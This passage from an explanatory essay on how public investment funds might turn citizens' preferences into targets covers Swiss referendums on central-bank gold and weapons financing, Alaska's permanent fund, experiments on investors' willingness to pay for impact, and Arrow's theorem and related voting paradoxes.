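Respondents to the Norwegian poll could agree to earn "a little less" because they were not asked how much less. In a referendum on a constitutional clause, voters accept or reject a finished text, which can include a figure. Voters in Switzerland and Alaska have voted on several such clauses for public funds and other public investors.

In Switzerland, anyone can propose a change to the federal constitution, called a popular initiative, and force a national vote on it by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The sponsors write the text. Parliament cannot alter it, but recommends a yes or no vote and may propose an alternative, called a counter-proposal. A constitutional change needs a double majority, which means a majority of voters nationwide and of the 26 cantons, the country's member states.

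### A gold rule with a number in it

The Swiss National Bank (SNB) is the country's central bank and one of its largest public investors. The constitution requires it to hold part of its reserves in gold but lets it choose how much. Between 2000 and 2005 it sold 1,300 of its 2,590 tonnes of gold as surplus. Politicians from the right-wing Swiss People's Party thought it had sold too cheaply, and in September 2011 they launched the initiative "Save our Swiss gold".

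The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Rettet unser Schweizer Gold (Gold-Initiative)»*, its report to parliament on the initiative, reproduces the text. The initiative proposed that the Swiss National Bank should never sell gold, should store all its gold in Switzerland within two years, and should hold at least 20 per cent of its assets in gold within five years.

A machine could follow the last rule by dividing the value of the bank's gold by the value of all its assets and buying gold whenever the ratio fell below 0.20. Nobody would have to decide what counts as "acceptable" or "a good balance".

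But the calculation depended on an accounting choice the sponsors had not made. Swiss company law lets a firm list an asset on its balance sheet only if the firm can dispose of it. The Federal Council pointed out that gold the bank could never sell might therefore be valued at zero, in which case the bank could buy gold forever without getting closer to 20 per cent. The Council thought a special law could fix this. Human officials would surely have asked for one, but an automated manager that took both rules literally would have kept buying.

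Voters rejected the initiative on 30 November 2014, and no canton voted in favour. The Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2014* (2015) records 580,528 votes in favour (22.7 per cent) and 1,974,137 against (77.3 per cent), on a turnout of 49.8 per cent.

The result is better evidence of what voters thought of the whole package than of the 20 per cent alone. According to *Goldener Käfig für die Nationalbank bleibt chancenlos* (Strasser, 2019), a survey after the vote found that the main reason for voting yes was a fear that Swiss gold was not safe abroad. If those voters had won, they would have fixed the composition of the bank's balance sheet to bring some gold home from London and Ottawa.

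### What the central bank had against the number

The SNB's chairman, Thomas Jordan, called the initiative "both unnecessary and dangerous". Jordan (2014) explained in *Sound money* that the bank's task is to keep prices stable, and that it had done so better in recent years than when its gold share was much higher. On this view, the sponsors had set a precise target for the gold share, which was the wrong quantity to target.

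The more serious objection concerned how the 20 per cent minimum for gold would interact with the ban on selling it. A central bank expands its balance sheet in a crisis by creating money to buy assets, and shrinks it later by selling them. Under the initiative, the bank would have had to buy gold as its balance sheet grew, but could not have sold any as the balance sheet shrank.

| Step | Total assets | Gold | Gold share |
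|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Expands fivefold in a crisis | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Halves its balance sheet | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Returns to its original size | 100 | 100 | 100% |

In the end the bank owns only gold. Norway's rule of holding 70 per cent in shares doesn't have this problem, because the manager buys or sells shares to restore the proportion. A fall in the gold price would also have forced the SNB to buy gold, which it could not have sold when the price later rose.

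Danthine (2014), in *Are central banks doing too much?*, made the case using the bank's policy at the time. Since 2011 the SNB, of which he was vice chairman, had bought euros whenever necessary to stop the franc from rising above a set limit. Under the gold rule, it would also have had to buy gold each time, and currency traders might have doubted that it would bear the cost. Traders could also have profited directly from the rule. The Local reported that Jordan had told Swiss newspapers that speculators would know the bank had to buy 70 billion francs' worth of gold that it could not resell.

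Danthine also objected that reserves the bank cannot sell are not really reserves. Switzerland would have had to amend its constitution before it could use the gold in an emergency.

Finally, gold pays no interest, so the bank would have had less profit to share with the federal government and the cantons. According to the government's report, gold returned an average of 1.2 per cent a year in francs between 1983 and 2013, and medium-term American government bonds returned 4.4 per cent. At those rates, moving 70 billion francs from the bonds to gold would have cost about 2.2 billion a year. Voters were in effect deciding how much income to give up for a feeling of security, though the text did not include this trade-off. The estimate depends heavily on the period used. Gold roughly tripled in price between the vote and the end of 2025, so the rule would have produced a huge gain on paper,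 but the bank could not have sold the gold to realise it.

In October 2014, Danthine called the limit on the franc "the central tool" of the bank's policy. The SNB abandoned the limit in January 2015, less than two months after the vote, as Jordan (2016) recalled in *Comments on Swiss monetary policy*. People who had voted no to protect that policy soon lost it. But the episode also supports the bank's general point, since a constitutional clause could not have been changed that fast.

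### Weapons makers and the 5 per cent threshold

The Group for a Switzerland without an Army and the Young Greens wrote the next initiative of this kind. It would have barred the SNB, foundations, and state and workplace pension schemes from financing any company that earned more than 5 per cent of its annual turnover from war material. The ban would have covered loans, shares and any fund that held such shares. These institutions would have had four years to dispose of existing holdings.

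The sponsors argued that the Swiss National Bank and the pension funds were using everybody's money without giving anybody a say. The bank held about 840 billion francs at the end of 2017, and the country's roughly 1,700 pension funds held about 820 billion in 2016, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Verbot der Finanzierung von Kriegsmaterialproduzenten»*.

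The text was much more precise than most ethical rules. It defined the companies, the forms of finance and the exceptions, which were mine-clearing equipment and hunting and sporting weapons. Campaigners cited Norway as proof that a fund could work with such a rule. The government replied that a company's status could change from one year to the next, and that it could not estimate how many companies the ban would hit, since many were small suppliers of parts. *Keine weiteren Einschränkungen für die Finanzierung von Kriegsmaterial* (Strasser, 2022) reports that the government considered the threshold almost impossible to check. This objection seems overstated for large listed companies, which publish their sales by division, but fair for a workshop that sells metal fittings to a tank maker.

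A percentage threshold can also exclude a small arms producer while permitting a much larger one. The rule would have permitted a conglomerate with 4 billion francs of missile sales out of 100 billion in total, but excluded a workshop with 60,000 francs of tank-part sales out of 1 million. Norway's coal criterion avoids this by adding absolute limits, in tonnes and megawatts, to the percentage.

On 29 November 2020, 1,081,684 people (42.5 per cent) voted yes and 1,460,650 voted no, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 29. November 2020* (2021). Turnout was 47 per cent, and only three cantons and one half-canton approved.

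Another initiative on the same ballot, on companies' responsibility for harm abroad, won the popular vote by 1,299,129 to 1,261,680 but failed because most cantons voted against it. The double-majority rule favours the status quo, as the 75 per cent threshold of Norway's Future Panel did. Researchers who surveyed voters afterwards thought that the campaign for corporate responsibility had brought out people who then also voted yes to the weapons initiative. If so, the share of Swiss citizens who appeared to want weapons makers out of their pension funds depended partly on what else was on the ballot.

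### The power to write the question

Voters in these referendums could choose only between the sponsors' text and the existing rules. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model of how much power this gives whoever writes the proposal. In the model, one person or body, the agenda-setter, makes a single offer, and the status quo stays in force if voters reject it. Each voter has an ideal amount and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

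Suppose a national fund has no money in social housing, and the middle voter wants 2 per cent, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. An official who wants 10 per cent proposes 3.9. That is 1.9 points above what the middle voter wants, but the status quo is 2 points below it, so the middle voter votes yes. Everyone who wants a larger share than the middle voter also votes yes, and the proposal passes. A proposal of 4.1 per cent would have failed. The fund ends up with almost twice the share the middle voter wanted, even though the vote was fair.

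If the middle voter's ideal is m and the status quo is a lower amount q, any proposal between q and 2m − q will win. For a middle voter who wants 2 per cent of the fund in housing, the official could get just under 3 if the fund already had 1, but could not pass any increase if it already had 2. An agenda-setter therefore gains most where voters are least happy with the existing rule. Romer and Rosenthal applied the idea to school budgets in Oregon, where rejecting the officials' budget could leave a district with far too little money.

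The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a defeat. A voter who judges only the amount will vote no if their ideal lies below the midpoint between the status quo and the proposal. Gold made up about 7.5 per cent of the SNB's assets in 2014 and the initiative proposed 20 per cent, so the midpoint was about 13.75 per cent. The majority may have wanted less gold, the same amount, or an increase to 12 per cent, so a manager could not conclude from the result that the Swiss wanted no more gold.

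The climate fund initiative of 2026 shows that sponsors do not always behave like the official in the example. The Social Democrats and the Greens wanted the federal government to pay between 0.5 and 1 per cent of national income, roughly 4 to 8 billion francs, into a new fund for climate protection and the energy transition each year until 2050. The government already had about 2 billion a year for these purposes, according to easyvote's *Klimafonds-Initiative*, a neutral guide for voters. The midpoint between that amount and the bottom of the proposed range was about 3 billion. Parliament would have chosen the amount within the range.

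Keystone-SDA's *Vote Climate fund initiative receives clear rebuff* (2026) reported that about 71 per cent of voters and every canton rejected the climate fund initiative on 8 March 2026. In a survey of 3,271 eligible voters, gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026) found that support had stayed within the left's core. The model assumes that the agenda-setter knows what the middle voter wants and asks for the most that can pass. Campaigners may misjudge what that voter wants, or may care more about putting a subject on the national agenda than about winning.

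A second proposal on the ballot weakens the agenda-setter. If parliament could offer 2 per cent for housing against the official's 3.9, the middle voter would prefer 2. Swiss voters had such a choice in March 2026, when they voted on an initiative to protect cash and on parliament's more moderate counter-proposal. The Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* explains that they could vote yes to either or both, and that a third question asked which they preferred if both passed. The counter-proposal won.

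But Parliament decides whether to offer this middle option. It made no counter-proposal on gold. On weapons, the lower house refused a request from the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Green Liberals to draft one. Swiss law already banned directly financing nuclear weapons and cluster bombs, but it banned buying shares in their makers only if the purchase was a way to get around that ban. Citizens who wanted to close that gap but did not object to investing in makers of tank parts could not vote for a proposal that did only that. The Dutch pension fund's board also controlled the options when it cut its panel's 10 per cent to a maximum of 5 before asking the members.

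Voters sometimes reject every plan put to them and get an outcome that was not on the ballot. When the Swiss National Bank set aside 1,300 tonnes of surplus gold, a committee of the upper house wanted to put the value into a permanent fund. According to the Swiss Federal Council (2001), the fund would have kept its value after inflation and shared its income for 30 years among the state pension, the cantons and a new foundation. The People's Party wanted the surplus to go to the state pension. Various plans failed at the ballot box and in parliament, so the standing rule for the bank's ordinary profits applied. The bank paid out 21.1 billion francs, two thirds to the cantons and one third to the federal government.

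### Alaska's binding vote and its advisory one

Alaska has a public fund that its voters created. The state received about $900 million from a sale of oil leases in 1969 and soon spent it. Governor Jay Hammond pressed for a way to save part of the revenue from the next oil boom, and in 1976 the legislature put a constitutional amendment to the voters. The fund needed an amendment because the constitution forbade setting aside particular revenues for particular purposes.

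In November 1976, Alaskans voted by about two to one for an amendment that requires the state to place at least 25 per cent of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income in a permanent fund. The alternative was to let all the money go into the ordinary budget. The state may use the fund's principal only for income-producing investments.

Alaska's amendment gives a manager exact instructions about saving but almost none about investing. If the state receives $1 billion in royalties, at least $250 million goes into the fund, and nobody may take it out. Like the Swiss gold rule, this is a one-way rule, but it applies only to new money, so it cannot distort the rest of the portfolio as the Swiss rule would have done. The amendment set no target return or level of risk, and it left the legislature to decide which investments to permit and how to use the income. From 1982 the state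 used part of that income to pay every resident an annual dividend.

In 1999 oil prices were low and Alaska had a deficit. The governor and legislature held an advisory vote on whether the state should use part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83 per cent voted no.

The question did not say how large the portion would be. Unlike the Norwegians in the poll, Alaskans voted no by a wide margin, probably because they suspected that the portion would come out of the cheque they received every autumn. When a question lets officials choose the amount, the answer may mostly measure how much voters trust them.

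Although the vote was not binding, politicians dropped the plan and avoided spending the fund's earnings on public services for more than 15 years. In 2016, after oil prices fell again, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, leaving $1,022 a person. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like any other spending. In 2018 the legislature passed a law letting it draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year for public services and dividends together. The state did not hold another referendum on these changes. The principal, which the binding vote of 1976 protects, has remained off limits.

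### The case for letting everyone decide

Supporters of referendums can point first to broad participation. Almost half the Swiss electorate voted on gold and on weapons, a far larger share than in the Dutch fund's vote or Vanguard's programme. People who disliked the results could not say that 49 strangers had decided them. Each person had one vote, regardless of wealth, and officials counted the votes without reweighting them.

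Experts also accept the authority of a referendum result. A week before the gold vote, Jordan said that in a direct democracy "sovereign voters make decisions" that may change the foundations of the monetary system, though he thought this change dangerous.

Supporters of binding referendums also argue that the results are harder to reverse. Norway's finance ministry can rewrite the oil fund's ethical guidelines within weeks, and Australian ministers can rewrite the Future Fund's direction as quickly. A government under pressure could not do that to a clause voters had put in the constitution. The best evidence is from Alaska, where politicians reversed the advisory vote when money ran short but left the binding one alone.

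If voters adopt a flawed clause, repealing it could take as long as the original initiative, unless parliament proposes the repeal itself. The gold initiative took more than three years from launch to vote, and the weapons initiative took more than three and a half. Drafters could reduce this risk by including an exception. For example, the gold text could have let the bank sell any gold it held above 25 per cent, which would have removed most of the ratchet and kept the minimum.

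Critics also doubt that voters know what they are deciding. More than a third of those surveyed after the gold vote could not correctly describe the initiative. A month before the vote, a poll had put support at 44 per cent, nearly twice the final figure. The SNB then stepped up its campaigning in the press. Voters may have learned about the ratchet, which would be a gain, or simply deferred to the bank, but nobody separated the two effects.

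That campaign was also awkward because the SNB helped persuade the owners not to give an instruction that it would have had to obey. The SNB knew more than anyone about how the rule would work, so silence would have left voters worse informed, but it was also defending its own freedom of action. An AI manager would be in the same position if the public asked it to explain a ballot on its own objective.

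Swiss and Alaskan voters can both reopen the question, but by different routes. Swiss campaigners published a new initiative in December 2024 that would have the SNB hold Bitcoin as well as gold in its reserves, this time without a set percentage. Alaskans cannot start a constitutional amendment by petition, and the legislature needs a two-thirds majority in each house to propose one. But if ten years pass without a constitutional convention, the state must ask voters whether to hold one. They last voted no in 2022.

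## Experiments on what investors would give up for their values

A ballot records whether people accept a single text, while an experiment can look for each person's limit. Researchers offer people two investments that differ in the good they do, let them pay extra for the one that does more, and vary the amount of good to see whether the payment changes. The most a person would pay is called their willingness to pay. Dividing it by the amount of good gives an exchange rate, for example in euros per tonne of carbon dioxide.

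People can overstate what they would pay when the payment is imaginary, so economists use real money. Most of the experiments below rely on a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. A participant states the highest extra fee they would pay for their preferred fund, and a computer then draws a fee at random. If the drawn fee is no higher than the stated one, the participant gets the preferred fund and pays the drawn fee. Otherwise they get the other fund.

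Suppose the greener fund is worth an extra €30 to someone. If they state €50 and the computer draws €40, they pay €40 for something they value at €30. If they state €10 and the computer draws €20, they miss out on a fund they would have bought at that price. Stating €30 avoids both mistakes.

### Ten times the carbon for six euros more

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, ran such an experiment in 2020 with members of a Dutch association of private investors. They analysed the answers of 196 people, who each chose between two funds with the same past return and risk rating. One fund also saved carbon dioxide, through verified projects that the researchers paid for. A €1,000 investment in that fund saved 0.5 tonnes for about half the investors and 5 tonnes for the rest. The screen also showed the saving in trees, kilometres of air travel and days of an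 average European's emissions. Each investor made seven choices at changing fees, which narrowed down the highest fee they would accept for the carbon-saving fund to within €1.25. For ten people picked at random, the researchers actually invested €1,000 and paid out its value after a year.

Investors would pay €42.49 on average for the fund that saved 0.5 tonnes and €48.78 for the one that saved 5, a difference that could easily be chance. If payments had risen in proportion to the carbon saved, investors would have paid about €425 for the second fund. Hardly anyone would pay that much to invest €1,000, so payments had to level off somewhere. But they were just as flat for savings so small that cost cannot have been the obstacle. Another 197 investors saw two green funds side by side, which saved 0.5 and 5 tonnes for some investors and 0.05 and 0.5 tonnes for others.

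| Fund saves | Other green fund on the screen | Average extra fee | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 t | 0.5 t | €28.01 | €560 |
| 0.5 t | 0.05 t | €36.89 | €74 |
| 0.5 t | none | €42.49 | €85 |
| 0.5 t | 5 t | €31.09 | €62 |
| 5 t | 0.5 t | €40.07 | €8 |
| 5 t | none | €48.78 | €10 |

The last column divides the fee by the tonnes. Similar people, asked in the same way, valued a tonne at anything from €8 to €560, depending mostly on how many tonnes the researchers offered them. If a company could cut its emissions for €40 a tonne, a manager who used the valuation from investors offered 0.5 tonnes would support the cut, while one who used the valuation from investors offered 5 tonnes would oppose it.

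Because investors would pay almost as much for a small emissions saving as for a large one, fund companies also have an incentive to offer the small one. European emission permits cost up to €30 a tonne at the time. At that price, a company would spend €15 to save half a tonne and could charge €42 for it, while saving 5 tonnes would cost €150 and bring in €49.

The investors understood what they were buying. Afterwards, 95 per cent could state the exact tonnage, and those offered 5 tonnes rated the fund's contribution to the climate as more meaningful. The method can also detect willingness to pay that rises in proportion to the benefit. When Heeb and colleagues varied past returns instead of carbon, investors would pay €12.82 for an extra 0.5 percentage points a year and €121.22 for an extra 5 points.

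Inexperience does not seem to explain the result either. The researchers repeated the experiment with 118 dedicated impact investors, most of them millionaires, whom they found through specialist networks and private banks. These investors would pay €48.38 for 0.5 tonnes and €49.64 for 5 tonnes.

### A different answer when the good comes in dollars

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, found that people pay more for shares in companies that do more good. They auctioned shares in invented companies to 832 people on two online platforms, all of whom had passed a quiz on the rules. Each participant had $2 to spend, and the researchers set aside $1 for a charity of the participant's choice. One company gave between 10 and 50 cents of its profit to the charity, another took that much from the charity's dollar and gave it to the shareholder, and a third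 did neither.

For each extra dollar that a company gave to charity, bids rose by 37 cents. The relationship was close to linear, so doubling the donation roughly doubled its effect on the bid. An extra dollar of dividend should have raised bids by a dollar but raised them by only 61 cents, which Bonnefon and colleagues attribute to inattention. If inattention weakened the response to charity equally, the true value of a charitable dollar was 0.37 ÷ 0.61, which is also about 61 cents.

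*Investor Valuation for Socially Responsible Assets* (Brodback, Guenster and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with students in Germany. Each asset paid €100 or nothing, with equal chances. Some assets also sent money to Greenpeace, the Red Cross or Transparency International if the student bought them. Students bid €5.01 more for an asset that gave €20 and €10.73 more for one that gave €40, or about 25 and 27 cents per euro donated.

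The finding that people pay more for a larger donation is firmer than the finding that they pay in proportion to it, because the second rests on only 242 of the 453 students. Brodback and colleagues dropped those who had bid more than €50 for the ordinary asset, whose average payoff is €50, and a few who had bid nothing. They thought these students had misunderstood the auction, which is plausible, since about 45 per cent of the students had overbid. But keeping only low bids for the ordinary asset favours students who bid low by accident, and that inflates the gap between this bid and their others. Among all 453 students, the premium for the €20 donation was indistinguishable from zero, while the premium for the €40 donation was still positive. In a draft of February 2024, Brodback and colleagues had also reported that students valued large donations but not small ones.

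In all three experiments, participants were willing to pay something for an investment that does good. In the two that measured the good in money, participants valued a dollar for charity at less than a dollar of their own. The results conflict on whether participants pay more when the investment does more good. Brodback and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and call for more experiments.

The results probably clash partly because participants in the two donation experiments saw several amounts, whereas 196 of the Dutch investors in the main experiment saw only one. Comparing amounts made the other 197 investors more sensitive to the size of the saving, but they would still give up only about 30 per cent more for a fund that saved ten times as much. The unit of measurement probably explains much of the remaining difference. It is easy to weigh 40 cents for a charity against 40 cents for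 oneself, but few people know what half a tonne of carbon dioxide is worth. Describing the same saving to some people in tonnes and to others in money would test this, but none of the three experiments did so.

In slides for a 2022 conference, Heeb and colleagues suggested that funds state their impact in money. This might make investors' answers more consistent, but someone would have to put a monetary value on a tonne of emissions before a public fund could ask its owners. The owners' exchange rate would then depend partly on that value. Suppose owners will give up 25 cents for each euro of harm avoided. Their exchange rate is €25 a tonne if officials value a tonne at €100, and €50 if officials value it at €200.

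### Whether the purchase has to change anything

Bonnefon and colleagues also tested whether people pay for the good a company does or for owning a company that does good. In one version of the auction, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share, and in the other only if they bought it.

Let α be the value a person places on a dollar that a company gives to charity when they own its shares, and β the value when they do not. If the charity gets the money whether or not the person buys, buying changes only who owns the share, so the bid should rise by α − β per dollar given. If the charity gets the money only when the person buys, the bid should rise by α per dollar. Someone who cares only about results has α equal to β and would bid nothing extra in the first case.

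Bids rose by 37 cents per dollar when the purchase made no difference and by 55 cents when it did. Correcting for inattention raises these figures to 61 and 85 cents, so β is about 24 cents. The gap was not statistically significant, and Bonnefon and colleagues found no evidence that people seek impact.

The data support a weaker conclusion. In a separate group that played for five times as much money, the figures were 30 and 56 cents. That gap was in the same direction and also fell short of significance. Weighting the two groups' results by their precision gives a gap of about 20 cents. If participants did not care whether their purchase made a difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about one time in 25, so they probably did care somewhat. But they still paid about two thirds of the extra amount when it helped nobody, and that money went to the researchers. Of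 the 718 participants who could also give to the charity directly, only 174 did.

### What better information does

The Dutch investors knew that their money would save a definite amount of carbon. Buyers of an ordinary green fund can't be sure of this, and they tend to be optimistic. In December 2024, Heeb, Kölbel and Weder asked 2,101 German private investors and 182 academics about a real fund of European shares that follows an EU climate benchmark (*Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, 2025). The median investor thought that keeping €10,000 in the fund for ten years would offset 10 per cent of an average German's emissions over that time, or 8 of about 80 tonnes. The median academic said 2 per cent, or 1.6 tonnes, and the most common answer among academics was zero.

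Most investors reasoned that the companies in the fund were clean, while most academics reasoned that someone who buys a share pays its previous owner, so the company gains only if demand for its shares makes raising money cheaper. The academics were far more hopeful about voting and talking to managers, which 91 per cent thought likely to help.

The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of investors what the academics had said. On a scale from −10 to 10, these investors' agreement that the fund made a relevant difference fell from 2.9 to −1.2. Still, 56 per cent preferred it to a conventional fund, compared with 62 per cent of those told nothing. The average extra fee they would pay on €1,000 was €4.67, compared with €6.11 in the group told nothing.

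The fees investors offered fell much less than the carbon estimate. Eight tonnes over ten years on €10,000 is 0.08 tonnes a year on €1,000, so the uninformed investors were offering about €76 a tonne. On the academics' median of 0.016 tonnes, the informed investors were offering about €292 a tonne. If the fee had fallen in proportion to the estimate, it would have been €1.22. This comparison is rough because nobody asked the informed investors for a new estimate in tonnes, and some may have moved only part of the way towards the academics' figure.

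Heeb, Kölbel and Weder suggest that some investors who seem indifferent to results do care about them but have the facts wrong. In their experiment, informing investors cut what they would pay for the green fund by about a quarter, and only that drop supports this explanation. Part of the drop may have had a financial reason, since the informed investors also lowered their expectations of the fund's return.

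Two explanations could account for what remained. Some people may follow a rule, such as not owning polluters, whatever the effect. Others may be paying for the satisfaction of having acted, which economists call warm glow. Both explanations predict a payment that barely depends on the tonnes. The Dutch investors reported feeling equally good about choosing 0.5 tonnes and choosing 5 tonnes, and those with stronger feelings would pay more. But they described their feelings after choosing, so choosing may have caused the feelings. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

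The distinction matters to a fund because owners who follow a rule can write it down as an exclusion for a manager to apply, while owners who want a warm glow may be equally happy with whichever fund has the better marketing. More thorough teaching might lead people to care more about results, as it did with the Dutch pension panel, though most of that shift had disappeared a year later.

### What people say and what they pay

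People can say they would pay far more for their values than their purchases imply. For *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation*, Rodemeier worked with an online supermarket that sold its customers carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. The shop lowered the price of the offsets for some customers and increased the carbon saved at the same price for others. Customers bought more offsets when the price fell but not when the saving grew, which implies that they would pay nothing for an extra tonne. The amount they would pay rose to €16 a tonne when the shop told them that it was contributing to the cost. In a survey, consumers said they would pay €238 a tonne. The study covered shoppers, not investors, but a fund that relied on such a survey would be using a carbon price about fifteen times the highest one implied by customers' purchases.

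Investors' actual holdings suggest a similar gap. *Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) matched American investors' survey answers from 2021 and 2022 to records of what each person owned. It found meaningful ESG holdings only among people who expected those investments to beat the market. This was true even of people who gave ethics as their main reason for ESG investing. On average, respondents expected ESG investments to earn 1.4 per cent a year less than the market, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova.

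Among investors with mainly ethical motives, 4 per cent of those who expected ESG funds to lag the market by more than half a point owned one, compared with 11 per cent of those who expected them to beat it by that margin, according to the trade site Enterprise Engagement. The low figures probably reflect inertia as well as reluctance to lose money, since even most of the optimists owned none. Some owners may also have persuaded themselves to expect good returns. Still, few people in this survey were knowingly accepting a lower return for the sake of their values.

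### From a €1,000 windfall to a citizen's income

Even when real money is involved, people may not answer seriously if the sums are tiny. In the German experiment, only ten of the 2,101 investors had their choices carried out, so someone who was willing to pay €6 but said €15 would lose about a fifth of a cent on average by exaggerating. Bonnefon and colleagues found no change in behaviour when they multiplied the stakes by five, but that only raised the largest donation from 50 cents to $2.50.

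Suppose a public fund holds €100,000 for every citizen, earns 3 per cent a year after inflation and pays each citizen the resulting €3,000. At the German investors' rate of €6.11 per €1,000 invested for one year, each citizen would give up €611, about a fifth of that income. At the Dutch investors' average of €45.67 per €1,000, each would give up €4,567, more than the whole income. Citizens seem very unlikely to vote for that. People may treat €1,000 from a researcher as a windfall and give some of it up easily, but they need their income for expenses such as rent. Alaskans voted heavily against a plan to use their fund's earnings, although the plan's sponsors promised to pay the dividend first.

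The Dutch and German figures differ by a factor of seven, for several possible reasons. The Dutch fund came with a guaranteed saving and the same past return as the alternative, while the German one had slightly lower past returns. The Dutch researchers left out six people who did not regard climate change as a serious problem. German participants marked their fee on a scale from €0 to €20 and saw a longer scale only if they chose the maximum, which may have kept their answers low.

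The participants also differ from citizen-owners. The Dutch investors were 62 years old on average, and 12 per cent were women. The German sample matched the country's private investors, but only 37 per cent of the Germans whom the researchers first contacted had invested in the previous ten years. A public fund's owners also include people who don't invest, many of whom would miss €611 much more than the participants would.

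Small experiments might also understate what people would give up. A participant who pays €6 alone does almost nothing for the climate, while a national fund's decision binds millions of owners at once. People who care about results could reasonably agree to pay more if everyone else had to pay too. The auctions and fund choices above did not test this, because each person decided only for themselves.

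If owners would pay the same amount however much carbon is saved, a budget describes their wishes better than a price per tonne does. They could, for example, allow the manager to give up 0.2 per cent of the fund's value each year and require it to save as much carbon as possible with that money. On €100,000, this would be €200 a year, which would buy 5 tonnes at €40 a tonne. A manager who only had to offer something green could stop at half a tonne. The owners might also want the budget to vary with the fund's returns. Brodback and colleagues' students bid €3.19 more for an asset that donated €40 only when it paid out well than for one that donated €40 only when it paid nothing, and the preference held among all 453 of them.

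## Combining many owners' answers into one target

Even if a government solved the problems in these experiments and knew exactly what each of a fund's owners wanted, it would still have to turn millions of answers into one instruction for the manager. Social choice theory, which studies this step, includes several proofs that people with clear and reasonable views can arrive at a collective answer that contradicts itself.

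### Majorities that go round in a circle

Take a fund with three equal groups of owners, who rank three possible goals.

| Owners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers | Return | Climate | Housing |
| Environmentalists | Climate | Housing | Return |
| Housing campaigners | Housing | Return | Climate |

Suppose a fund's owners are split equally among savers, environmentalists and housing campaigners. Savers and housing campaigners rank financial return above climate. Savers and environmentalists rank climate above housing. Environmentalists and housing campaigners rank housing above financial return. Whichever goal the fund adopts, two thirds of its owners would prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

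Majorities prefer return to climate, climate to housing, and housing to return, so a manager who obeyed the latest majority would have to rebuild the portfolio after every vote. If the government held a single series of votes instead, whoever set the order would choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote would always win. For example, if owners first voted between return and climate, return would win and then lose to housing.

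Cycles arise only from particular mixes of opinions, and they may be uncommon. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, cite several researchers who consider them rare in practice, though the question is not settled. But nobody can rule out a cycle in advance without knowing something about how owners' views relate to one another.

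### Arrow's theorem

The economist Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, asked in 1950 whether a better rule than majority voting could avoid the problem. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one. The collective ranking had to be consistent, so that a group that puts return above climate and climate above housing also puts return above housing. Lecture notes by Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, give the modern version of his other conditions:

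- The rule works for any rankings that people may hold.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

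Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when there are at least three options and two people. His original list had five conditions, including two in place of the unanimity condition above.

The argument can be shown with two owners, Anna and Ben. Suppose the rule ranks return above climate when Anna prefers return and Ben prefers climate. Now let Anna rank return, climate, housing, and let Ben rank climate, housing, return. The rule puts return above climate, by assumption, and climate above housing, because both owners do. To be consistent, it must put return above housing, which follows Anna's preference over Ben's. By independence, it must do so whenever Anna prefers return to housing and Ben prefers housing to return. Repeating the argument with the goals in other positions shows that the rule follows Anna's preference in every disagreement, which makes her a dictator.

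The rule could instead treat every disagreement as a tie. Suppose Anna ranks return first, then climate, then housing, while Ben ranks housing first, then return, then climate. Both put return above climate, so the rule does too. They disagree about housing's position relative to both return and climate, so the rule ties housing with each. But if return is above climate and climate is tied with housing, return must be above housing, which contradicts the tie between return and housing.

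Dropping any one condition makes a rule possible. Clubs often drop independence by giving points for each place in a ranking, and Arrow worked out an example of what can follow, adapted here to a fund. Three owners rank four themes and give four points to their favourite, then three, two and one. Two of them rank climate, nature, housing, health. The third ranks housing, health, climate, nature. Climate wins with 10 points to housing's 8. If the government removes nature from the list and owners score the remaining themes from three to one, climate and housing tie at 7. Every owner ranked nature below climate, yet removing it changed the result. An official could exploit this by adding options that nobody expects to win.

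Arrow considered only rules that use the order of people's preferences, because he assumed that the strength of those preferences could not be meaningfully measured. A fund that asks its owners how much return they would give up learns more than it could from a ranking. It can then use rules that Arrow's proof does not cover, although people can misreport amounts as well as rankings.

### Three majorities and one contradiction

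A government might avoid rankings altogether and ask its owners to accept or reject statements. Three equal groups could answer as follows.

| Owners | Match the market's return | Exclude weapons makers | The two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Savers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Objectors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group's position is coherent. The optimists think the fund can have both, while the savers and the objectors think it has to choose, and they make opposite choices. Yet two thirds of owners accept each statement, so the manager receives two instructions and an official finding that nobody can carry out both.

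Majority votes on connected questions can produce inconsistent answers. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where one majority of judges can find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's conduct would have breached it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit proved that changing the required majority does not remove the problem. No rule for combining yes-or-no judgments can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent views people may hold, gives everyone equal weight, and treats every statement the same way.

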